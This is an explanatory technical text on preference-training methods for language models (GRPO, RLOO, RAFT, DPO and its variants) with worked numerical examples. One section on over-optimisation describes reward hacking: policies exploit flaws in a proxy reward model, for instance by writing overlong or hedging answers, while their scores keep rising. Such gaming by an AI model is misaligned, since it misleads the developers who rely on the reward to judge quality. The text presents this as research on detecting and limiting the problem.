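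GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response with a positive advantage contains a clumsy sentence, training makes that sentence more probable too. A value model would allow different advantages for different tokens. Without one, GRPO relies on clumsy sentences also appearing in bad responses over many samples. GRPO keeps the rest of PPO, including the probability ratio and clipping. Its original form also keeps the KL penalty against the reference model, but adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

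If all four responses had scored 1.0, every difference from the mean would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Exact ties are rare with a reward model but common when a program marks answers right or wrong. For a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct in 43% of cases, and the computation used on them is wasted.

RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", is similar to GRPO. REINFORCE, from 1992, is the oldest policy gradient method, and in its plain form it multiplies the gradient by the reward. RLOO first subtracts a baseline from the reward, which is the average reward of the *other* responses in the group. With the same four scores, the baseline for the first response is the mean of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.67, and its advantage is 1.33. The other advantages are 0, −0.67 and −0.67. Leaving a response out of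 its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline doesn't depend on that response. RLOO also treats the whole response as a single action and, in its basic form, makes one update per batch, so it doesn't need clipping. Winata and colleagues list GRPO and RLOO under REINFORCE, along with ReMax, whose baseline is the score of the response that the policy produces when it always picks the most probable token.

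The two sets of advantages differ only in scale. RLOO's are the differences from the group mean multiplied by 4/3, and GRPO's are the same differences divided by 0.61. This scale matters mainly across groups. Suppose the reward model scores four responses to another prompt 1.01, 1.00, 0.995 and 0.995. The responses are practically equal in quality, and the gaps between their scores are certainly smaller than the reward model's error. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives the same advantages as before, +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. With GRPO, the policy would learn as much from this noise as from a real difference, whereas RLOO's largest advantage would be 0.013.

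Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes the division for a related reason: dividing gives undue weight to prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. It also stops averaging the loss within each response. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a bad answer with an advantage of −0.82 gets a push of −0.0082 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00082 if it has 1,000. This gives the policy an incentive to write long answers when it is likely to be wrong. DAPO, a recipe that another group published the same year, also drops the averaging within each response. The two groups reached this change separately, which is some support for it.

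DAPO makes two further changes. It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. It also raises the upper end of the clipping range, because the usual range favours tokens that are already likely. With an upper limit of 1.2, one batch can encourage an increase in a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012 for a rare token. However, the experiments in both papers were mainly on mathematics with checkable answers, and such ties in particular are a much smaller problem with a learned reward model.

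### RAFT

RAFT dispenses with advantages altogether. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss. Then the new policy writes new responses and the process repeats. For the four responses in the example, the three methods do this:

| Score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | RAFT |
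|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.63 | +1.33 | Fine-tune on it |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Discard |
| 0.5 | −0.82 | −0.67 | Discard |
| 0.5 | −0.82 | −0.67 | Discard |

A developer who can run SFT can also run RAFT, because it uses no value model, probability ratio or clipping. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen in turn, so each model needs to be in memory only for the steps that use it. RAFT is also hard to destabilise, because every update is supervised learning on text that the policy generated.

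RAFT throws away most of the information in the reward model's scores. Like SFT, it never directly lowers the probability of bad responses, which preference training was meant to do. Sampling more responses also helps less and less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four responses is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77, so each doubling of the number of samples raises the best score by less. A developer who picks the best responses from the whole batch, instead of the best for each prompt, will mostly be training on easy prompts.

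### When the score rises and the answers get worse

All these methods train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but the scores only roughly match what people like. With enough training, the policy produces responses that score highly but that people don't like, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The reward model's score can't be used to detect over-optimisation, because it keeps rising even after over-optimisation begins. The developer needs a judge that played no part in training. People are the best choice, and the alternative is a different model, preferably one trained on different data. At regular intervals, the developer samples responses to a fixed set of prompts and has the judge compare them with the SFT model's responses. Over-optimisation begins when the judge's rating starts to fall while the reward does not.

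Length and KL divergence are easier to track, and they give earlier but less certain warnings. Longer responses may be better, so it helps to check whether the policy still wins when both answers are about the same length. KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model, also normally rises during training. If it rises while the judge's rating stays flat, the policy is moving away from the SFT model without improving.

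In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the classic measurement of over-optimisation. Collecting human judgements throughout a training run would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy with PPO and tracked the gold score during training. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one.

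The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For PPO, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta_{\text{o}}$, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$, governs how soon the gain runs out. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{o}} = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence reaches 20, and by a divergence of 148 the policy is back where it began. Lower $\beta_{\text{o}}$ to 0.35 and the peak rises to 2.24 and comes at a divergence of 41. For best-of-$n$, the curve has $d$ in place of $\log d$. Gao and colleagues chose that form after seeing results for $n$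 up to 1,000 and then tested it on $n$ up to 60,000, where it held.

As the proxy reward model grew in the PPO runs, $\alpha$ stayed almost the same but $\beta_{\text{o}}$ fell, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, no proxy did much better than guessing. Going over the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

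Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes, so this is the weakest of their results.

Their finding on the KL penalty most challenges standard practice. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy score but no better gold score. The penalty affected quality in the same way as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings, and they ran most of their experiments without a penalty.

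The gold score most likely falls, rather than just levelling off, because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent noise in the proxy would not be enough to cause a fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus such noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of each point gained on the proxy is real and half is noise, so the true reward still rises. But if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns that length is good, and the policy writes longer and longer answers until they are unlike any that labellers ranked. Gao and colleagues mention having seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, with very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

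The main weakness of the design is that the gold model stands in for a person. It therefore leaves out the ways in which human judgements themselves miss what people want, such as when labellers choose an answer because it looks right. In a well-known example, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly and the policy learned to hedge. If so, the reward model learned the labellers' preferences correctly, and a better reward model would not have helped.

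### Attempts to limit it

One remedy is to return to step 1 before the reward model becomes unreliable, and train it on new comparisons between the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues calculate from their curve that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta_{\text{o}}\, d \log k$. In the example above, four stages would raise it from 1.79 to about 4.3. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and the formula cannot hold for ever larger $k$, so it is more believable that the score would rise than that it would rise by this much.

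Another approach is to combine several reward models and score responses conservatively. The developer trains, say, five on the same comparisons and gives each response the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty that grows with their disagreement. A response that exploits a quirk in one model will usually score lower on the other four. This method cannot catch an error that all five share. If they all learned from the comparisons that long answers are good, they will agree about a long answer, and their scores will not reveal the error. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues fairly summarizes the result, saying that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

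How much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the improvement over the starting policy can be at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

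where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is the smaller, the developer is stopping too early and could push harder. Once $K$ passes the other term, more pushing cannot raise the limit and may just exploit the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes this a sobering result for anyone who hopes to buy a way out with data. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%.

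They tested the prediction with an updated version of the gold-and-proxy design. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score reached with each proxy grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, which fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. However, it fitted only slightly better than $\log M$ for the smallest proxy, and slightly worse when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

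This formula is not a reliable way to set a KL limit for a PPO run, though. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of stored responses, and left policy training and human judges to future work. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit that suits best-of-$n$ could be much too tight for PPO.

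Training without a reward model does not avoid overoptimization either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods.

### Choosing the settings

**The KL coefficient.** OpenAI's coefficient of 0.02 is a light penalty. With two possible answers, training can raise the probability of one from 10% to 90% if it scores only 0.09 higher than the other, a gap that means about 52% of people would prefer it. The InstructGPT experiments support a light penalty, since a heavier one lowered the reward and did not restore the lost abilities. If the penalty mostly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, then a light penalty should work as well as a heavy one when developers use an independent judge and are willing to stop training. The case for a heavier penalty is strongest when there are few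 comparisons or the judge is too expensive. When a program checks the answers, the score stays reliable however much the policy changes, and DAPO omits the penalty. A coefficient copied from another run is useful only if the rewards are on the same scale. If the reward model's scores are twice as spread out, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much.

**Samples per prompt.** PPO can work with one response per prompt because the value model supplies the baseline. GRPO and RLOO need at least two because they compute the baseline by averaging rewards across responses to the same prompt. The error in that average shrinks with the square root of the group size, so going from 4 to 16 responses halves the error but quadruples the compute per prompt. A batch of 512 responses can cover 128 prompts with four responses each or 32 prompts with sixteen. Large groups make most sense when good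 responses are rare, because a group without a good response has nothing worth reinforcing. If the reward model gives every response a different score, small groups are already informative, and using more prompts is probably better.

Larger reward models worked better in the gold-and-proxy experiments, which used proxies of up to 3 billion parameters. But in OpenAI's preliminary experiments for InstructGPT, policies trained against a reward model of 6 billion parameters were as strong as those trained against larger ones. Both results fit the idea that a larger reward model helps until something else, such as the number or consistency of the comparisons, becomes the bottleneck. Enlarging the reward model also takes less memory than enlarging the value model, because the reward model is frozen during the run and needs about an eighth of the memory per parameter. A developer who drops the value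 model by using GRPO or RLOO can use some of the memory saved for a larger reward model.

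## Training offline on a fixed set of comparisons

PPO and GRPO optimize the shared objective by trial and error, but the objective also has an exact solution with a short formula. Nobody can compute this solution for a language model, but Rafailov and colleagues used it to derive DPO, which needs only stored preference pairs and a loss about as simple as the one for a reward model.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

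For a single prompt, the best policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ then moves the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

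The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

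The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B 90%, their rewards are 0.3 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A's factor is $\exp(3)$, about 20, and B's is 1, so the products are 2.01 and 0.90. After rescaling, the best policy gives A a probability of 69%.

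With two answers this is easy. For a language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response it could write, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ responses of exactly ten tokens. DPO gets around the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is 0.193 for A and −0.107 for B. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.107, recovers the rewards of 0.3 and 0. But under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels to leave $0.193 - (-0.107) = 0.3$.

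The last step puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and inserts the reward difference into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues omits the minus sign from this loss. Minimising the loss as printed would train the policy to favour the rejected responses.

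The log-ratio of a response, $h = \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. In terms of $h$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(h_w - h_l))$. Researchers call $\beta h$ the implicit reward because it serves as a reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This addition changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

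For each pair, a training step needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The dataset is fixed, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and keep only the policy in memory during training. By the rough figures used earlier for PPO, a policy of 7 billion parameters then takes 112 GB, compared with 252 GB for PPO's four models of that size.

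The gradient of the loss shows what each step does:

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta(h_l - h_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\beta(h_l - h_w))$ sets how strong this push is. It is 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly, and approaches 0 as the policy gets the pair clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this factor, and the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over in its summaries of Reddit posts.

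### A lower loss with a less likely answer

The derivation concerns the exact optimum, and a finite set of pairs does not pin that down. Here are two possible results of training on one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | $h_w$ (chosen) | $h_l$ (rejected) | Margin $\beta(h_w - h_l)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result 1 | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Result 2 | −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

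A developer would hope for Result 1, in which the chosen response is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as under the reference model. In Result 2, the chosen response is only about a seventh as probable as under the reference model, but the loss is lower because the rejected response's probability has fallen by a far larger factor. If both responses become less probable, some other responses must become more probable, and the loss contains no term for them.

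The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To study the effect in its simplest form, they trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts at the lowest point of each run, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.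 When the pair was "Yes" and "No", the chosen token also lost probability, but mainly to other spellings of "yes".

Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. None of these can fully explain it, since it appeared with one prompt and one token, and also in models without the SFT stage.

Razin and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A language model stores a vector for every token, and a token is probable if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves this context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a toy example, that the chosen token is "No", with vector (1, 0), and the rejected token is "Never", with vector (1, 1), while "Yes" has vector (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and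 "Never" is (0, −1), because the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1, of "No" by 0 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's context vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected response, it is

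$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They tested this by ranking the pairs in two public datasets by CHES score, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and training on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses gained. Counting how many edits separate the two texts, which others had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

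Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, most of which the models already refused. They had each model write two responses to every prompt in a benchmark of such requests and marked refusals as preferred. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" and "Never".

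Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. An open question usually has many good answers, so the probability that one answer loses can move to another good one. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several research groups found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

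### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The most direct remedy is to choose better pairs. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Training on human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the problem, because the chosen and rejected responses were more distinct. Discarding 85% of a dataset is a large loss, though, and may be less acceptable when the pairs cover many subjects.

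A second remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, so that a fall in that response's probability directly increases the loss. This also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in the chosen response's probability. All of its experiments included the term, so they don't measure how much displacement the term prevented.

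Other researchers change the penalty for drift. DPO takes its penalty, the KL divergence, from the shared objective. The KL divergence is one of the $f$-divergences, a family in which a function $f$ sets the penalty for each ratio $t = \pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. DPO does not meet this condition, because the KL divergence has $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at about 0.37. SquaredPO, a new loss that does meet it, was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks and held up better when training went on too long. The condition has not been proven sufficient, and the proof applies to ideal solutions, not to the course of training.

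*ACPO* (2026) restrains the chosen and rejected responses to different degrees, in models that handle images and text. In its measurements of DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then sank to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. Since +2 is still above the reference model, the chosen responses lost only part of their early gain, whereas displacement in the strict sense requires ending below the starting point. DPO, IPO and a third variant all ended with nearly the same margin, about 27, although their chosen rewards differed. The margin that most training software plots therefore does not show the problem, and a developer has to plot the chosen reward separately.

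### What the variants change

There are now dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss. In the table, $h$ is the log-ratio to the reference model, $a$ is the average log-probability per token, and $o$ is the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p = e^{a}$.

| Method | Loss | Data | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)$ | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | $\big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Pairs | Yes |
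| KTO | $1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z))$ if good, $1 - \sigma(\beta(z - h))$ if bad | Single rated responses | Yes |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma)$ | Pairs | No |
| ORPO | SFT loss $-\ \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | Pairs | No |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w) + \log \pi(y_l))$ + SFT loss | Pairs | No |
| RRHF | $\max(0,\ a_l - a_w)$ for every pair in a ranking + SFT loss on the best | Rankings | No |
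| PRO | Repeated choice of the best remaining response + SFT loss | Rankings | No |

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so if every labeller prefers the same response, training can keep widening the gap without limit, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO instead sets a target for the gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Result 1 above has a gap of 3 and an IPO loss of 4, while Result 2 has a gap of 8 and a loss of 9, so IPO reverses DPO's ranking of the two. The IPO loss still depends only on the gap, so a chosen response at −2 and a rejected one at −7 would give a loss of zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO too.

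KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from ratings of single responses rather than pairs, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that chatbot users often give without seeing an alternative. It compares each response with a baseline $z$, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Rating responses separately also helps training recover a good response that has lost probability. Suppose the good response stands at −2 and the bad response to the same prompt at −100. DPO's factor for the pair is about 0.00006, so it barely raises the good response's probability. KTO's update for the good response does not depend on the bad one, and with $z = 0$ the corresponding factor is still about 0.25.

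SimPO removes the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100, and the rejected one has 200 tokens and −160. The chosen response is more probable as a whole, but the rejected one has the higher average, at −0.8 per token against −1, so SimPO would treat the pair as misranked. Averaging keeps length from dominating the comparison, and the constant $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the chosen response should lead. Without a reference model, the loss doesn't measure drift from the starting model, so the learning rate and the length of the run have to limit it.

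ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage. It starts from the pretrained model, trains on the chosen response with the SFT loss, and adds a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. A response with a probability of 0.5 per token has odds of 1, and one with 0.4 has odds of 0.67.

The last three methods appeared in 2023, at about the same time as DPO, and treat the problem as ranking. In SLiC-HF, the ranking loss for a pair is zero once the chosen response leads by the margin $\delta$. RRHF has no margin, so its ranking loss is zero as soon as the order is right. PRO uses a whole ranking and trains the model to choose the best response from all of them, then the second best from the rest, and so on. If three responses, ranked from best to worst, have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.7 and −1.0, the probability of choosing the best is 41%, and the probability of then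 choosing the second best is 57%. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. DPO extends to rankings in the same way, using the implicit rewards.

Wang and colleagues report conflicting findings about what keeps such methods from overfitting. A KL penalty worked best for SLiC, the forerunner of SLiC-HF, while the SFT loss worked best for RRHF. They suggest that models of different sizes may need different ranking losses, since the SLiC experiments used models of at most 2 billion parameters and RRHF used one of 7 billion. But the SLiC experiments also used similarity to a reference text instead of human preferences, so size is only one possible reason for the conflict.

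### Putting the judgement into words

Some offline methods need no new loss at all. They write the judgement into the training text and use ordinary SFT.

The simpler version attaches a label to each response. In one system that Wang and colleagues describe, high-quality responses were preceded by a prefix naming GPT-4 and low-quality ones by a prefix naming GPT-3. The model learns to produce each kind of response after its prefix, and the developer always supplies the GPT-4 prefix when the model is used. This makes use of weak responses that SFT would have to discard. However, the labels are crude because they are based on which model wrote a response and not on how good it was, so a poor answer from GPT-4 still gets the GPT-4 prefix.

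Chain of Hindsight puts a good and a bad response to the same prompt into one training text, each preceded by a phrase such as "good" or "bad". The model learns to predict the second response with the first in its context, so it learns from a direct comparison. The loss covers only the response tokens. To prevent overfitting, the method also hides random words during training and adds an ordinary SFT loss. After training, the developer adds "good" after the prompt when using the model.

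Other groups train models on dialogues that contain a weak answer, a comment on it and an improved answer. These models became better at improving their own answers.

These methods need no reference model or value model, and few new settings. But they still raise the probability of bad responses under the bad label, and only the contrast between the labels lowers it under the good one. If the model confuses the labels on an unfamiliar prompt, it may give a bad response, because it was trained to produce the responses that people rejected. However, written feedback can carry much more information than the single bit in a preference pair, including why one response was worse.

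### Whether the variants differ in practice

Papers that propose a new loss usually show it beating DPO. Such results are hard to trust when the new method was tuned carefully and DPO was not. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, therefore trained eight losses from the same SFT model on the same pairs, searching over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the two responses in a pair. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise losses, with separate terms that push the chosen response up and the rejected one down. KTO was not in the comparison, but its loss is also pointwise.

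The choice of loss made little difference on the easiest task, summarising Reddit posts with a model of 3 billion parameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons and ASFT won 87.2%, while the SFT model won 35.6%.

Differences appeared with Llama 3.1 8B and a broader set of instructions. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the SFT model won 2.6% of comparisons, the pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%, and the pairwise methods between 19.0% and 21.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of up to two percentage points, so methods within a group are hard to tell apart. The difference between the groups is more certain. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pointwise and pairwise methods gave the largest gap on every measure. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but the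 results for a 3-billion-parameter model on these instructions were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste model capacity. Even when a policy already ranks a pair correctly, a pointwise loss keeps pushing the chosen response up and the rejected one down. This can shift the scores of all responses to that prompt together without improving the ranking. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts, so more capacity remains for harder pairs. They support this with small controlled experiments and measurements on real data, but still call it a hypothesis.

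The same property makes likelihood displacement possible. If pairwise losses still produce better chat models, that is some evidence that displacement does little harm in ordinary conversation. The comparison did not test refusals, so it gives no evidence about whether displacement harms them.

Results for ORPO suggest that the SFT term recommended as a safeguard against displacement may lower performance. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with an AI judge, ORPO scored 14.8% in its original form, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate SFT stage first and only the comparison term afterwards, it scored 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Putting the SFT term back into that second stage lowered the score to 13.4%. In the runs with an SFT term, it weighed at least as much as the comparison term, so a lighter one might lower the score less.

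Tuning mattered as much as the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, and adding one raised ASFT's win rate on the summaries by 43.4 percentage points.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites an even larger comparison with a similar result, a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one variant would be expected to look better by chance, so the correction lowers the threshold for each to 0.25%. Such a strict test can also miss small real improvements. The sensible default is plain DPO or another pairwise loss, with the effort spent on tuning and data. The reasons to choose a variant are mostly practical. For example, KTO can use ratings of single responses, and SimPO suits cases where there isn't enough memory for a reference model.

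### Settings and data for a run

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. For a pair in which people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 7.4 at 0.5. Training usually stops long before the odds change that much, so the learning rate and the number of steps limit drift at least as much as $\beta$ does, and it makes sense to tune all three together. Values of $\beta$ do not carry over to SimPO, which multiplies $\beta$ by a per-token average instead of a sum.

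The learning rate has to be low. The original DPO experiments used batches of 64 pairs and gradually raised the learning rate to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, compared with $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for their SFT stage. They made one pass through the pairs, and more passes raise the risk of over-optimisation. In the *ACPO* experiments, the chosen reward under DPO began to decline markedly after 1,000 steps. As in online training, a developer should check responses that the model generates, because even a held-out set of pairs contains only two responses per prompt.

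An unusual case shows how badly training can go for answers outside the pairs. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The answer had to be two numbers in square brackets. The table gives the share of answers in the correct format on a held-out group of requests.

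| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

GRPO gave the lowest reward to every malformed answer the model produced. Under DPO, nothing corrected the model if it drifted into malformed answers that no pair contained. Stylianou and colleagues blame the failures on DPO's lack of exploration, meaning the model never tries its own answers during training. They add that a low $\beta$ lets the model drift further from where it started, while a very high one can constrain it too much, which would fit the larger model's fall to 10% at $\beta = 1.0$. The row for $\beta = 0$ means little for DPO, because the standard loss is then constant and gives no gradient. The study gives a good reason to check the format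 of generated answers, but it is a poor basis for choosing $\beta$ in a chat model because it covers only two very small models, one task with two-number answers, and held-out requests that all concern vocal clarity.

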